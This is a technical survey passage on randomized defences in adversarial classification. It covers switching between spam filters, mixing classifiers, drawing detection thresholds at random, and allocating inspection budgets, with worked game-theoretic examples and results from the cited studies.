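Colbaugh and Glass collected about 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006 and used the oldest 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages for these tests. They compressed more than 250,000 word frequencies into 20 combined features. One naive Bayes filter used all 20. The switching defence used two filters with 10 randomly chosen features each, so the two would share about five features on average.

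Their simulated spammer added the same shift $a$ to the features of every spam message, choosing $a$ to maximize

$$\sum_i \text{loss}\big(y_i,\,w^{T}(x_i+a)\big)-\alpha\lVert a\rVert^{3}$$

Here $x_i$ is a message, $y_i$ is its true class and $w$ is the filter's weight vector. The sum measures how badly the filter performs, and the last term penalizes large changes. Colbaugh and Glass varied the penalty $\alpha$ to produce attacks of different strengths. They computed one attack against the single filter and a separate one against the switching pair.

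A similar test on KDD Cup 99, a public collection of network traffic, used 1,000 normal connections and 1,000 denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a system with traffic. The single classifier used 30 features, and the two switching classifiers used 15 each.

| Test | Single filter | Two filters, switched evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, no attack | 98.4% correct | 96.2% correct |
| Spam, attacked | 66.1% | 86.8% |
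| Spam, attack as large as any in the real data | about 65% | about 90% |
| Spam, attack 1.5 times as large | 54% | about 80% |
| Network intrusion, strong attacks | falls to 50% | stays above 90% |

The first two rows come from one paper and the rest from another, which explains the slightly different figures for similar attacks.

Because only half of the messages were spam, these percentages overstate how well the single filter caught spam. If the attack did not change how the filter classified legitimate mail, an accuracy of 66.1% means that it caught only about a third of the disguised spam. The switching pair caught about three-quarters. By the same reasoning, the single filter caught about one disguised message in ten under the strongest attack.

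Randomizing lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points when spam was not disguised. On these figures, switching is more accurate overall once about one spam message in ten is disguised. That estimate gives equal weight to blocked legitimate messages and missed spam, and Colbaugh and Glass did not report how many of the extra errors were of each kind.

They also tried using the more accurate filter two-thirds of the time. This did worse than the even split, especially under strong attacks, as their theorem predicts.

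The spammer in these tests changed feature values directly, without rewriting any emails. Each combined feature depends on many words, so adding one word would change several features at once, and a real spammer might not be able to produce the calculated shift. Colbaugh and Glass also compared switching only with an ordinary fixed filter. In the same papers, they developed a fixed filter trained to anticipate the spammer's changes, and its accuracy hardly declined over four years of later mail without retraining. They did not test whether switching does better than that filter, or whether the two methods work better together.

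The 2013 slides add a test on malware detection and show the results only as graphs. In *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries*, Colbaugh and Glass (2013) reported that switching outperformed standard fixed methods in both applications they studied.

### How well an attacker can copy a mixture

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out how much of the benefit of switching depends on how different the filters are. They first showed that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed classifier from examples, an attacker can learn it just as efficiently from its verdicts. The attacker collects messages and the filter's verdicts on them, then runs the same kind of learning algorithm the defender used. Because the filter itself fits those verdicts perfectly, the algorithm can produce a copy as close to perfect as the attacker likes,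 given enough messages.

An attacker cannot perfectly copy a randomized filter. Suppose the defender has two filters and uses the weaker one with probability $p$. The weaker filter misclassifies a share $\varepsilon_1$ of ordinary messages, and the better one misclassifies a share $\varepsilon_2$. The disagreement rate $\Delta$ is the share of messages on which the two filters give different verdicts. The attacker can observe as many verdicts as they want and fits a single classifier to them.

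Where the filters agree, the attacker learns the verdict exactly. Where they disagree, one verdict appears with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. The attacker does best to predict the commoner verdict, and is wrong with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. The copy's overall error rate is therefore

$$\Delta\cdot\min(p,\,1-p)$$

which is largest at $p=1/2$, where it equals $\Delta/2$.

Take $\varepsilon_1=5\%$, $\varepsilon_2=3\%$ and $\Delta=6\%$. Out of 100 ordinary messages, the filters then perform as follows.

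| | Better filter right | Better filter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker filter right | 93 | 2 |
| Weaker filter wrong | 4 | 1 |

They disagree on six messages, so the attacker's copy of an even mixture is wrong 3% of the time.

Accurate filters cannot disagree much. There are only two possible verdicts, so whenever the filters disagree, one of them must be wrong. This means that

$$\Delta\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$$

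Two filters that are each wrong on 1% of messages can disagree on at most 2%, and an attacker can copy their even mixture with an error rate of at most 1%. A defender could make copying harder by using less accurate filters, but they would make more mistakes on ordinary mail.

Vorobeychik and Li saw this trade-off in experiments on the public Enron email collection. They first trained fixed filters, using naive Bayes and support vector machines, and had the attacker train the same kind of filter on the defender's classifications. The attacker could copy both kinds, as Vorobeychik and Li's theorem predicts. Copying worked considerably better with support vector machines, which the researchers attribute largely to support vector machines being the more effective learning method. A learning algorithm that is better at recognizing spam can also make it easier for the attacker to predict what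 the filter will block.

Vorobeychik and Li then split the features into two sets with no overlap, trained a filter on each, and switched between the two evenly. This made the attacker's copy noticeably less accurate when the defender had little training data. The benefit faded as the amount of data grew, which they explained by the two filters becoming more accurate and so more alike. A large email provider has far more training data than these experiments used, so it should expect a small benefit by this measure. But the experiments measured only how accurately the attacker could copy the filter, not how much disguised spam got through.

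### Mix evenly or use the better filter

To decide how much to randomize, Vorobeychik and Li gave the defender a score that rewards errors in the attacker's copy and penalizes errors on ordinary mail:

$$\beta\,\Delta\min(p,1-p)-(1-\beta)\big[p\varepsilon_1+(1-p)\varepsilon_2\big]$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, says how much the defender cares about being copied. As $p$ rises from 0 to $1/2$, each unit of $p$ gains $\beta\Delta$ from the first term and loses $(1-\beta)(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$ from the second. Both rates are constant, so if it pays to move away from 0 at all, it pays to go all the way to $1/2$. Beyond $1/2$ the attacker's copy improves again and the defender uses the weaker filter more, so the score can only fall. The best strategy is therefore to mix evenly if

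$$\beta\Delta>(1-\beta)(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$$

and to use the better filter alone if the inequality is reversed. If the two sides are equal, any $p$ up to $1/2$ is equally good.

In the example, the condition is $6\beta>2(1-\beta)$, so the defender should mix if $\beta$ is above one quarter. This all-or-nothing rule surprised Vorobeychik and Li. They had expected the best mixture to shift gradually towards the better filter as its advantage grew, as it commonly does in other uses of randomization for security.

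They acknowledged that the score doesn't include any actual attack and so can't be used to choose $\beta$. They then modeled targeted and indiscriminate attacks, the two kinds that Barreno and colleagues had distinguished in 2006.

### Targeted attacks

In Vorobeychik and Li's targeted attack, the attacker finds a single message that one of the filters gets wrong. If the defender happens to use that filter, the attack always succeeds. If the defender uses the other, it succeeds with probability $1-\Delta$, the probability that the two filters agree. The attacker's overall chances are

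$$\text{against the weaker filter:}\quad p+(1-p)(1-\Delta)=1-(1-p)\Delta$$

$$\text{against the better filter:}\quad (1-p)+p(1-\Delta)=1-p\Delta$$

Against an attacker who wants to do the most damage, the defender does best when attacks on either filter are equally likely to succeed, as in the earlier two-filter game. Here that happens at $p=1/2$, where the attack succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$. The answer is the same if the attacker targets whichever filter best matches the observed verdicts, because the defender uses that filter more often.

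In the example, the attack succeeds every time if only the better filter is used. Choosing between the two filters at random with equal probability reduces the attack's success rate to 97% but raises the error rate on ordinary mail from 3% to 4%.

In the targeted model, $\beta$ can be read as the share of messages that are targeted attacks, with the rest being ordinary mail. The attacker's best chance of success is $1-\Delta\min(p,1-p)$, or 1 minus the error rate of the copy, so a defender who wants to make as few errors as possible faces exactly the trade-off in the earlier score. With the example's numbers, mixing helps only if more than a quarter of all messages are targeted attacks. If one successful attack is as bad as 100 ordinary errors, mixing helps once about one message in 300 is a targeted attack.

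Under Vorobeychik and Li's theorem for targeted attacks, the even split is best whatever the error rates, because the calculation leaves out ordinary mail. They recognized that this leads to a strange conclusion. The defender would do best to find two filters that are as different as possible, even if they are bad, and attacks would succeed more often when the filters were more accurate. They took this as a sign that it is a mistake to consider only targeted attacks, not as a reason to use bad filters.

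### How often a disguise beats both filters

The benefit in the example is only 3 percentage points because the example assumes that a message that fools one filter also fools the other with probability $1-\Delta$, or 94%. This treats the attacker's message as a random piece of ordinary mail. But the attacker has picked a message that one filter gets wrong, and the filters may disagree much more often on such messages.

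The table of 100 messages shows how large the difference can be, if we treat them all as spam. The weaker filter misses five messages, and the better one misses only one of those five. A spammer who sent one of the five at random would therefore get past the better filter 20% of the time, well short of 94%. A message chosen at random from the better filter's three misses would get past the weaker filter a third of the time. An even mixture of the filters would then limit the spammer's success rate to 67%. The best mixture uses the weaker filter with probability 6/11 and lowers that limit to 64%.

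Vorobeychik and Li mention their assumption in a footnote and write that it doesn't affect their analysis. It has little effect on the best probabilities, but it can greatly change how much the defender gains.

The benefit can also be smaller than their formula suggests. A spammer who knows both filters could look for the one message in the table that both get wrong. That message gets through every time, whatever $p$ is. Vorobeychik and Li also discuss this attacker and note that it is unclear how hard such messages are to find.

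Colbaugh and Glass's spam test suggests that the benefit of mixing can be well above the formula's limit. Their two filters had an average error rate of 3.8% on unattacked mail, so they cannot have disagreed on more than 7.6% of it. The formula would then limit the benefit to 3.8 percentage points, but switching between the filters was 20.7 points more accurate under attack than using the single filter. The comparison isn't exact, because the single filter used all 20 features and the penalty limited how far the spammer could change a message. Still, two filters can agree on nearly all ordinary mail and classify disguised spam very differently. If they check different words, padding a message with harmless words that only one of them checks won't change the other's classification.

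A spammer can respond by adding harmless words of both kinds. This takes more words, so the protection depends on the spammer being unwilling to make that many changes, as it did with the random SpamAssassin weightings.

### Indiscriminate attacks

In Vorobeychik and Li's simplest version of an indiscriminate attack, the attacker affects a random share $f$ of all messages, and both filters then get every affected message wrong. The defender's error rate is

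$$f+(1-f)\big[p\varepsilon_1+(1-p)\varepsilon_2\big]$$

The defender's choice of $p$ has no effect on the first term. It matters only for messages the attack does not affect, and the better filter makes fewer errors on those. If the attack affects half of all messages in the example, the better filter alone misclassifies 51.5% of them all and the even mixture misclassifies 52%.

Running the better filter alone is best except when attacks on it affect more messages than attacks on the weaker one and the attacker targets whichever filter best matches the observed verdicts. The defender can then use the weaker filter as a decoy by running it half the time. Vorobeychik and Li thought this would be uncommon because the two attacks would usually affect about the same share of messages.

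That conclusion is sensitive to small differences. If an attack on the weaker filter affects 50% of messages in the example, the decoy is worthwhile once an attack on the better filter affects more than about 50.5%. But the decoy fails if the attacker works out which attack does more damage. Vorobeychik and Li proved that using the better filter alone is always best against such an attacker in this model.

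Real spammers have no reason to alter messages that already get through. Vorobeychik and Li's second version allows for this by letting the attack fall more heavily on messages that the attacked filter classifies correctly. This strengthened the case for randomizing, but they concluded that the defender should still usually choose the better filter.

Vorobeychik and Li's formula for an attack on the better filter appears to contain an error. It subtracts a term that should be zero when the defender uses only that filter. Under their general formula, if an attack reverses 80% of the attacked filter's correct verdicts and leaves its existing errors unchanged, the better filter used alone gets 80.6% of messages in the example wrong. The best mixture uses the weaker filter two-thirds of the time and gets 79.8% wrong. But it also raises the error rate on unattacked mail from 3% to 4.3%, so a defender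 would rarely want it, and Vorobeychik and Li's practical advice still holds.

In both versions, an affected message fools whichever filter the defender uses, and this assumption largely rules out any benefit from switching. The assumption fits a spammer who rewrites a sales pitch until it no longer resembles spam, but not one who pads millions of messages with words chosen to defeat a particular filter. Colbaugh and Glass simulated the second kind of spammer, which made the same change to every spam message but designed that change around the defender's filters, and switching helped a great deal. Whether a defender should randomize depends less on how many messages the attacker alters than on whether a change that fools one filter also fools the other.

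Vorobeychik and Li wrote that spam tends to be indiscriminate, while spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message for a particular victim, is more targeted. On that view, there is little reason to randomize most spam filtering. They acknowledged that real attacks are not clearly one or the other. In their follow-up, *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), they separated learning from the decision about what to do with each message, and randomized the decision.

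### A more general rule for two classifiers

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved a similar all-or-nothing rule without relying on the disagreement rate for ordinary inputs. Their attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities but not which one will be drawn, and chooses the best permitted change for each input separately. They focused mainly on image classification, but their proof covers any two classifiers and almost any limit on what the attacker may change.

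For a given input, the attacker may be able to fool neither classifier, only the first, only the second, both with the same change, or both but only with different changes. In the last case, the attacker has to choose which classifier to target and succeeds with probability $\max(p,1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=1/2$. In the other four cases, the attacker's chance of success is constant or linear in $p$. The average over all inputs can therefore bend only at $p=1/2$, so the defender's best choice is always an even split or a single classifier.

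Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the two classifiers' error rates under attack, and let $S$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker has to bet. Mixing helps exactly when

$$S>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

and the even mixture's error rate is then $(\eta_1+\eta_2-S)/2$. Suppose one filter gets 70% of attacked messages wrong and the other 60%. If $S$ is 30%, the even mixture gets 50% wrong, which is better than either filter alone. If $S$ is 10% or less, the defender should use the second filter by itself.

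This rule is more useful than one based on ordinary disagreement, because $S$ measures how often the attacker needs to know which classifier the defender has drawn. It is also harder to apply, because estimating $S$ requires a search for the best attacks, whereas the defender can measure disagreement on ordinary mail by running both filters. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that $S$ is hard to make large in practice, because a change that fools one classifier often fools another.

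The rule is compatible with the 3/7 mixture in the earlier two-filter game. In that game, the spammer had to choose one type of disguise for all messages, while Dbouk and Shanbhag's attacker can choose a different type for each message.

### More than two filters

Vorobeychik and Li's exact results cover only two filters. With three or more, their formula for the attacker's copying error gives only an upper limit, because the attacker may do better than by copying a single filter. Suppose the defender uses three filters equally often, and each is the odd one out on a different 4% of messages. Any two filters then disagree on 8%. A copy of one filter is wrong when the defender has drawn another filter and the two disagree, which happens $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 8\%\approx 5.3\%$ of the time. An attacker who copies the majority verdict is wrong only when the defender has drawn the odd one out, which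 happens $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 12\%=4\%$ of the time.

With three or more classifiers, the choice is also no longer just between an even split and no split. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that with three, the defender needs to consider only ten mixtures: each classifier alone, an even split between any two, an even split among all three, and mixtures that give one classifier half and the other two a quarter each. With more than three, they use an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities step by step against the best attack it can find. Colbaugh and Glass instead recommend equal shares for any number of filters, because their theorem assumes that attackers can defeat whichever filter they study.

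More filters could in principle bring a larger benefit. If an attacker can fool each of five classifiers on 80% of inputs, Dbouk and Shanbhag's lower limit on the attacker's success rate against the best mixture is a fifth of that, or 16%. Reaching this limit would require that no single change fools two classifiers at once. Splitting the features more ways helps prevent such changes, but it leaves each filter with fewer features and probably makes it less accurate on ordinary mail.

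Later work on malware suggests that the limit is far off. Rashid and Such (2023) found in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* that attackers could often evade detectors that switch between models, partly by building several substitute models and keeping the modified malware that fooled most of them.

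## Choosing the detection threshold at random

Switching between filters helps only if the defender has several good ones that respond differently to disguised spam. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) keeps one classifier and randomizes only its threshold. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) later proved that random thresholds on a suitable score are enough even when the defender can choose any classifier.

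Lisý and colleagues list spam filtering among the uses of their method, but their running example is a server under a password-guessing attack. An intrusion detection system counts login attempts per second, and the defender decides how high the count must be before a person investigates. A low threshold causes many false alarms about users who have forgotten their passwords, while a high one gives the attacker more guesses.

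### The ROC curve and the attack just below the threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every possible threshold. Its vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of attacks that the classifier detects. Its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate events that it flags. Both rates are 0 when the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, and 1 when it is so low that the classifier flags everything. A good classifier's curve rises steeply from (0, 0) because, as the threshold falls, the classifier detects most attacks before it flags much legitimate activity.

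Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, set out the usual way to pick a point on the curve. Lowering the threshold pays as long as the slope of the curve is greater than

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false positive}\times\text{share of legitimate events}}{\text{cost of a false negative}\times\text{share of attacks}}$$

In one of their examples, legitimate events outnumber attacks five to one and both errors do equal harm, so the ratio is 5. The defender should lower the threshold as long as each percentage point added to the false positive rate adds at least five points to the detection rate. If a missed attack does 25 times as much harm as a false alarm, the ratio falls to 1/5, and the defender should flag far more events.

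This method assumes that attackers behave the same way wherever the threshold is. But a password guesser who knows that the alarm goes off above 10 attempts per second will make exactly 10, and can run a private copy of the detector to check that this doesn't trigger the alarm. The detector then catches none of these attackers, however good its ROC curve, because the curve describes attacks that weren't adjusted to the threshold. If the defender lowers the threshold to 5, the attacker slows down to 5. The attack still succeeds, though it does less damage, and the defender has to deal with the extra false alarms all the time.

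If the defender draws the threshold at random, an attacker making 10 attempts per second is sometimes caught. The attacker has to choose between a strong attack that may fail and a weaker, safer one.

### The payoffs

The defender chooses a threshold $t_d$ between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses a number $t_a$ in the same range and launches the strongest attack that a threshold of $t_a$ would let through. The attack succeeds if $t_a\le t_d$.

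Some attackers don't adapt, and attack with the same strength whatever the defender does. The ROC curve describes how well the classifier detects them. Together with the false alarms, they give the defender a background cost of

$$c(t_d)=C_{FP}\,\mathrm{FP}(t_d)+C_{FN}(t_d)\,\big[1-\mathrm{TP}(t_d)\big]$$

where FP and TP are the false and true positive rates, $C_{FP}$ is the cost of false positives, and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of missing an attack, which may rise with the attack's strength. For each attacker who doesn't adapt there are $A$ who do, so the share who don't is $1/(1+A)$. The defender's payoff is

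$$U_d=\begin{cases}-c(t_d)-A\,C_{FN}(t_a)&\text{if }t_a\le t_d\\-c(t_d)&\text{if }t_a>t_d\end{cases}$$

and the adaptive attacker's is

$$U_a=\begin{cases}r(t_a)&\text{if }t_a\le t_d\\-p&\text{if }t_a>t_d\end{cases}$$

The reward $r$ could be the number of passwords tried per second, and the penalty $p$ could be the loss of an internet address that the defender has blocked. An attacker can also choose not to attack and get 0. Like Dalvi and colleagues' game, this one isn't zero-sum.

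### A worked example

Lisý and colleagues use a game with simple numbers in one of their proofs. At threshold $t$, the false positive rate is $1-t$ and the true positive rate is the smaller of $2(1-t)$ and 1. Each kind of error costs 1, and there are two adaptive attackers for each one who doesn't adapt. The background cost is then $1-t$ for thresholds up to $1/2$ and $t$ for higher ones.

Without adaptive attackers, the best threshold is $1/2$. It catches every attack but flags half of the legitimate events, giving the defender a loss of $1/2$. Adaptive attackers would respond by attacking at exactly $1/2$, which would raise the defender's loss by 2, to 2.5.

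The example needs a convention at $t=0$. Under a literal reading of the payoff formula, an attack of strength 0 succeeds against every threshold, but Lisý and colleagues define the damage from adaptive attackers only for strengths above 0. The example therefore treats strength 0 as no attack. A threshold of 0 flags everything, which stops adaptive attackers and gives the defender a loss of 1. Any higher fixed threshold gives a loss of at least 2.5, so the best fixed threshold is 0.

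The attacker's reward is $1+t$ and the penalty is 1. Let $D(t)$ be the probability that the defender draws a threshold below $t$ and so catches an attack of strength $t$. The attacker expects to earn

$$(1-D(t))(1+t)-D(t)$$

which is zero or less when

$$D(t)\ge\frac{t+1}{t+2}$$

The defender wants to use thresholds as close to $1/2$ as possible without making an attack worthwhile, so it sets $D(t)$ equal to this fraction for every strength up to $1/2$. The fraction rises from $1/2$ to $3/5$ over that range. The defender therefore uses a threshold of 0 half the time, spreads 10% of the probability over the thresholds between 0 and $1/2$, and uses $1/2$ itself the remaining 40% of the time, so attacks stronger than $1/2$ always fail.

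The attacker is now indifferent between staying out and any attack up to strength $1/2$. By the usual convention, the attacker stays out. The defender could make sure of this by using the low thresholds slightly more often. The expected cost is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\int_0^{1/2}\frac{1-t}{(t+2)^2}\,dt+\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac12=1-\ln 1.25\approx 0.777$$

which is 22% less than the best fixed threshold costs.

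Allowing an attack would not reduce the defender's loss. An attack is worth making only if it succeeds at least a third of the time, so it would add at least $2/3$ to a background loss of at least $1/2$.

Even the best mixture is a poor detector. Every threshold the defender uses catches all the non-adaptive attacks, so the entire loss of 0.777 comes from false alarms. The defender flags about 78% of legitimate events, compared with 100% under the best fixed threshold.

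### Infinitely many thresholds, or two

The optimal mixture uses every threshold between 0 and $1/2$. If the defender may use only 0 and $1/2$, the attacker's best attack is at $1/2$, because a weaker one carries the same risk for a smaller reward. To deter it, the defender has to use 0 at least 60% of the time, which brings the cost to 0.8.

If the defender can also use a threshold of $1/4$, it can move some of the probability from 0 to $1/4$. This threshold still catches an attack at $1/2$ and causes fewer false alarms than a threshold of 0, so the cost falls to 0.789. Adding another threshold between any two neighbouring ones lowers the cost in the same way, so no finite set of thresholds is optimal, though the gains soon become tiny.

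| Thresholds available | Defender's expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0 only | 1 |
| 0 and 1/2 | 0.800 |
| 0, 1/4 and 1/2 | 0.789 |
| Six, evenly spaced from 0 to 1/2 | 0.782 |
| All | 0.777 |

Two thresholds are enough for about 90% of the possible saving.

Lisý and colleagues proved that if neither the background cost nor the damage from adaptive attackers varies by more than $\Delta$ between neighbouring thresholds on a grid, the defender's best mixture on the grid is at most $2\Delta$ worse than the best mixture overall. For costs that range from 0 to 1, they estimate that about 120 thresholds guarantee a gap below 0.05, provided the background cost is convex (bowl-shaped). The bound can greatly overstate the loss. In the example, it is no use because the damage jumps from 0 to 2 as soon as the threshold rises above 0, yet two thresholds come within 0.023 of the optimum.

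### Why it pays to commit

The defender gets the cost down to 0.777 only by committing to the mixture. Once attackers stay away, a defender who was free to change would always use the threshold $1/2$ and reduce the cost to 0.5, but attackers who expected this would come back.

If both sides choose at the same time in the two-threshold version, the defender's mixture in the Nash equilibrium is the same as the Stackelberg one, using 0 with probability 60%. But the attacker now attacks at $1/2$ with probability 25%, so using $1/2$ gives the defender an expected loss of $0.5+2\times\tfrac14=1$, the same as using 0. The defender's expected loss is therefore 1, compared with 0.8 in the Stackelberg game, and randomizing does no better than the best fixed threshold.

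A defender who commits first does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. The defender can commit to the Nash strategy, and the attacker will then choose a best response that is at least as good for the defender as the equilibrium one. In their small example, one action gives the first player a higher payoff than the other whatever the opponent does. If both players choose at once, the first player uses the better action and gets 1. By committing to use the worse action half the time, the first player changes the opponent's best response and gets 2.5.

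The same logic contradicts Lisý and colleagues' result that a rational defender never uses a threshold whose background cost alone exceeds the total cost of the best fixed threshold. The result is true in a Nash equilibrium, but a defender who commits may want such a threshold as a deterrent. If false positives cost 3.2 in the worked example, a threshold of 0 costs 3.2, and the best fixed threshold, which is now 1, costs 3. Using 0 two-thirds of the time and 1 otherwise deters every attack and costs only 2.47.

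Researchers have studied the same question for applicants who adjust what they report to get a loan or a university place. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) showed that randomness can improve accuracy when the classifier uses a single feature. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) note that the best randomized classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, because a mixture can put all its probability on one classifier. They prove that it is strictly better if the best fixed classifier still makes errors and two fixed classifiers tie for best but have no best response in common. The worked example doesn't meet the second condition, because 0 is the only best fixed threshold, but randomizing still helps. Their proof also assumes that an applicant's best response is the one that causes the most errors, which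 fits spammers better than applicants because some applicants deserve to pass.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, randomize the threshold for a different reason, to give similar people similar prospects. With a fixed threshold, an applicant just close enough to reach it will make the effort and pass, while an almost identical applicant just out of reach fails. Drawing the threshold from a spread-out distribution makes their prospects similar. In their model, applicants respond to the threshold actually drawn, so randomizing can't bring the error rate below that of the best fixed threshold.

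### Why mixing no longer repairs a ROC curve

Random thresholds were already a standard tool for a different problem, repairing dents in ROC curves, where a threshold does worse than a mixture of its neighbours. Suppose a high threshold catches 50% of attacks with 10% false positives, a middle one catches 60% with 20%, and a low one catches 90% with 30%. Provost and Fawcett show that choosing between two classifiers with a weighted coin can give any combination of rates on the straight line between them. A fair coin between the high and low thresholds catches 70% of attacks with 20% false positives. The middle threshold catches only 60% at the same false positive rate, so the usual advice is never to use it.

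Lisý and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails against adaptive attackers, because they change their attacks in response to the coin. Suppose the strongest attacks that get past the high, middle and low thresholds do 12, 5 and 2 units of damage. The attacker gains whatever damage the defender suffers and loses 2 if caught. Against the middle threshold, the attacker does 5 units of damage every time. When the coin chooses between the high and low thresholds, the attacker can do 2 units for certain or try for 12 and succeed half the time. The stronger attack earns $6-1=5$ on average, so the attacker chooses it, and the defender's average loss is 6 units instead of 5.

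Flipping the coin catches more of the attackers who don't adapt, but it increases the damage from those who do. With other numbers, it could reduce the damage from both. For example, if the high threshold let through only 8 units, the attacker would still try the stronger attack, and the average damage would be 4. The defender therefore has to work out the attacker's response before discarding the middle threshold.

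### Savings in intrusion detection

Lisý and colleagues tested the method on ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. Their main examples were detectors for password cracking and for Skype supernodes, computers that relay traffic for other Skype users. The 11 allowed thresholds were the best fixed threshold and ten others evenly spaced by false positive rate. Half of the attackers adapted. False positives had a weight of 15, because legitimate traffic is much more common than attacks. The attacker's reward rose with the strength of the attack to a maximum of 10, and the penalty was 2.

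In both examples, committing to the best mixture made the defender's loss over 10% lower than under the best fixed threshold, and adaptive attackers reduced the strength of their attacks by more than half. They set their attacks at the lowest threshold the defender ever used, so the defender never caught them, and the lower loss came entirely from the weaker attacks. Choosing the fixed threshold with adaptive attackers in mind was only slightly better than ignoring them.

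Lisý and colleagues then calculated the savings for 34 more ROC curves.

| How the players move | Average saving over the best fixed threshold | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Defender commits first (Stackelberg) | 15% | 5% to 20% |
| Both choose at once (Nash) | 9% | 0.5% to 14% |

Nash play saves less mainly because the attacker also randomizes. In the main examples, the attacker used each of the defender's thresholds about equally often, including the high ones that allow strong attacks.

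These savings include the cost of the extra false alarms and are relative to the best fixed rule, so they are more informative than the 2008 SpamAssassin results, which lacked such a comparison. But they are calculated from assumed costs, with no real attackers involved. The model also assumes that all adaptive attackers have the same rewards, that the defender knows those rewards, and that an attacker can place an attack exactly at any chosen threshold.

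Lisý and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 20 in a test with two thresholds. As it rose, the defender's payoff improved and the defender needed the low threshold less often. At a penalty of 5, the defender could stop all adaptive attacks by using the low threshold often enough. The two-threshold version of the worked example behaves in the same way. With a penalty of 5, the defender needs the threshold of 0 only 23% of the time, and the defender's loss falls to 0.62. With a penalty of 0.1, the defender needs it 94% of the time and reduces the loss by only 3%. Spammers are close to the low-penalty case, since they lose almost nothing when a message is blocked.

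### False alarms in a mail filter

Weakening the attacks requires the defender to use some very low thresholds. In one of the main examples, the defender used the threshold that was best against non-adaptive attackers 54% of the time, but 13.5% of the time used one with a false positive rate just below 0.8. Using that low threshold 13.5% of the time is enough to flag more than one in ten legitimate events on average. An intrusion detection team might cope with this if alarms are quick to check. A mail filter with the same strategy would apply a rule that blocks nearly four out of five legitimate messages about one time in seven.

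Commercial filters block legitimate mail far less often. The *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested eleven products on 1,177 legitimate messages, and nine of them blocked none. Each product's score is the percentage of spam caught minus five times the percentage of legitimate mail blocked, with a small allowance for newsletters, and a product needs at least 98 to pass. Even a filter that caught all spam could block only about 0.4% of legitimate mail and still pass. It could therefore use a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.8 for at most one message in 200, even if its other thresholds blocked no legitimate mail.

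A threshold chosen this rarely barely deters spammers. If it is the only one that would catch a particular disguise, the disguise is worth using unless being caught costs the spammer at least 199 times as much as a delivered message earns.

How much blocking is tolerable depends on what happens to a blocked message. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* treats blocking one legitimate message as being as bad as missing 999 spam messages if the filter deletes what it blocks, and as bad as missing 9 if the sender can send the message again. Blocking 100 out of 1,000 legitimate messages would therefore do as much harm as missing 900 spam messages at a ratio of 9, or 99,900 at a ratio of 999. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* found that even an ordinary naive Bayes filter was useful at a ratio of 9 but not viable at 999. Very low thresholds are more plausible if flagged messages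 only go through a slower check.

The defender can also set a firm limit on false alarms and randomize the threshold within it. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2017) did this in *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers*, a study of how to detect people smuggling data out of a company. They used records of 5,864 users' Google Drive uploads over 12 weeks and sorted the users into seven types. The defender set a threshold for each type on the amount uploaded in six hours, and the average false-alarm rate could not exceed 1%.

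Durkota and colleagues calculated how much data an insider could steal before being caught, assuming that the insider replaces normal uploads with stolen data and that data stolen later counts for less.

| Defender's thresholds | Data taken by the insider |
|---|---|
| Each type's threshold set to give 1% false alarms | 65.3 MB |
| Best fixed thresholds | 33.6 MB |
| Best random thresholds | 23.7 MB |

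Randomizing reduced the loss by 29% compared with the best fixed thresholds, without exceeding the 1% limit on false alarms. Choosing good thresholds for each type of user made a larger difference. Some of the gain from randomizing may come from the coarse grid, in which each threshold was four times the one below it. Fixed thresholds on this grid may leave part of the 1% unused, whereas randomizing between thresholds can use all of it.

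A limit of 1% would still be too loose for mail. A filter at that limit would lose about five points on Răileanu and Luca's test, enough to fail even if it caught every spam message.

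## Spreading a limited inspection budget at random

When flagged messages go to a person for closer inspection, the defender is limited by how much time reviewers have. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* considers how to allocate that time when attackers know the inspection policy. Li and Vorobeychik criticized earlier work on learning against adversaries for ignoring such operational constraints and considering only fixed decisions.

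The approach comes from research on physical security. In the standard model, as Vorobeychik describes it in *Adversarial AI* (2016), a defender has too few resources to protect every target and commits to an allocation, which may be random, before the attacker chooses a target. In a mail filter, the targets are the kinds of message an attacker could send.

### Learning first, deciding second

An ordinary filter estimates how suspicious a message is and acts directly on that estimate. Li and Vorobeychik separate the two steps. They first train a model on past mail to estimate the probability $p(x)$ that a message with features $x$ is malicious, and use this estimate only to infer what attackers would like to send. They then set the probability $q(x)$ that the defender acts on such a message, taking evasion and the budget into account. According to Vorobeychik, acting can mean blocking the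 message or sending it for forensic analysis.

The defender doesn't have to retrain the model when the budget changes. If half the inspectors are away, for example, the defender only has to redo the second step.

The defender can cover more kinds of message by inspecting some of them only part of the time. If it instead inspected the most suspicious messages until the budget ran out, attackers would stay just below the cut-off, like the password guesser facing a fixed threshold.

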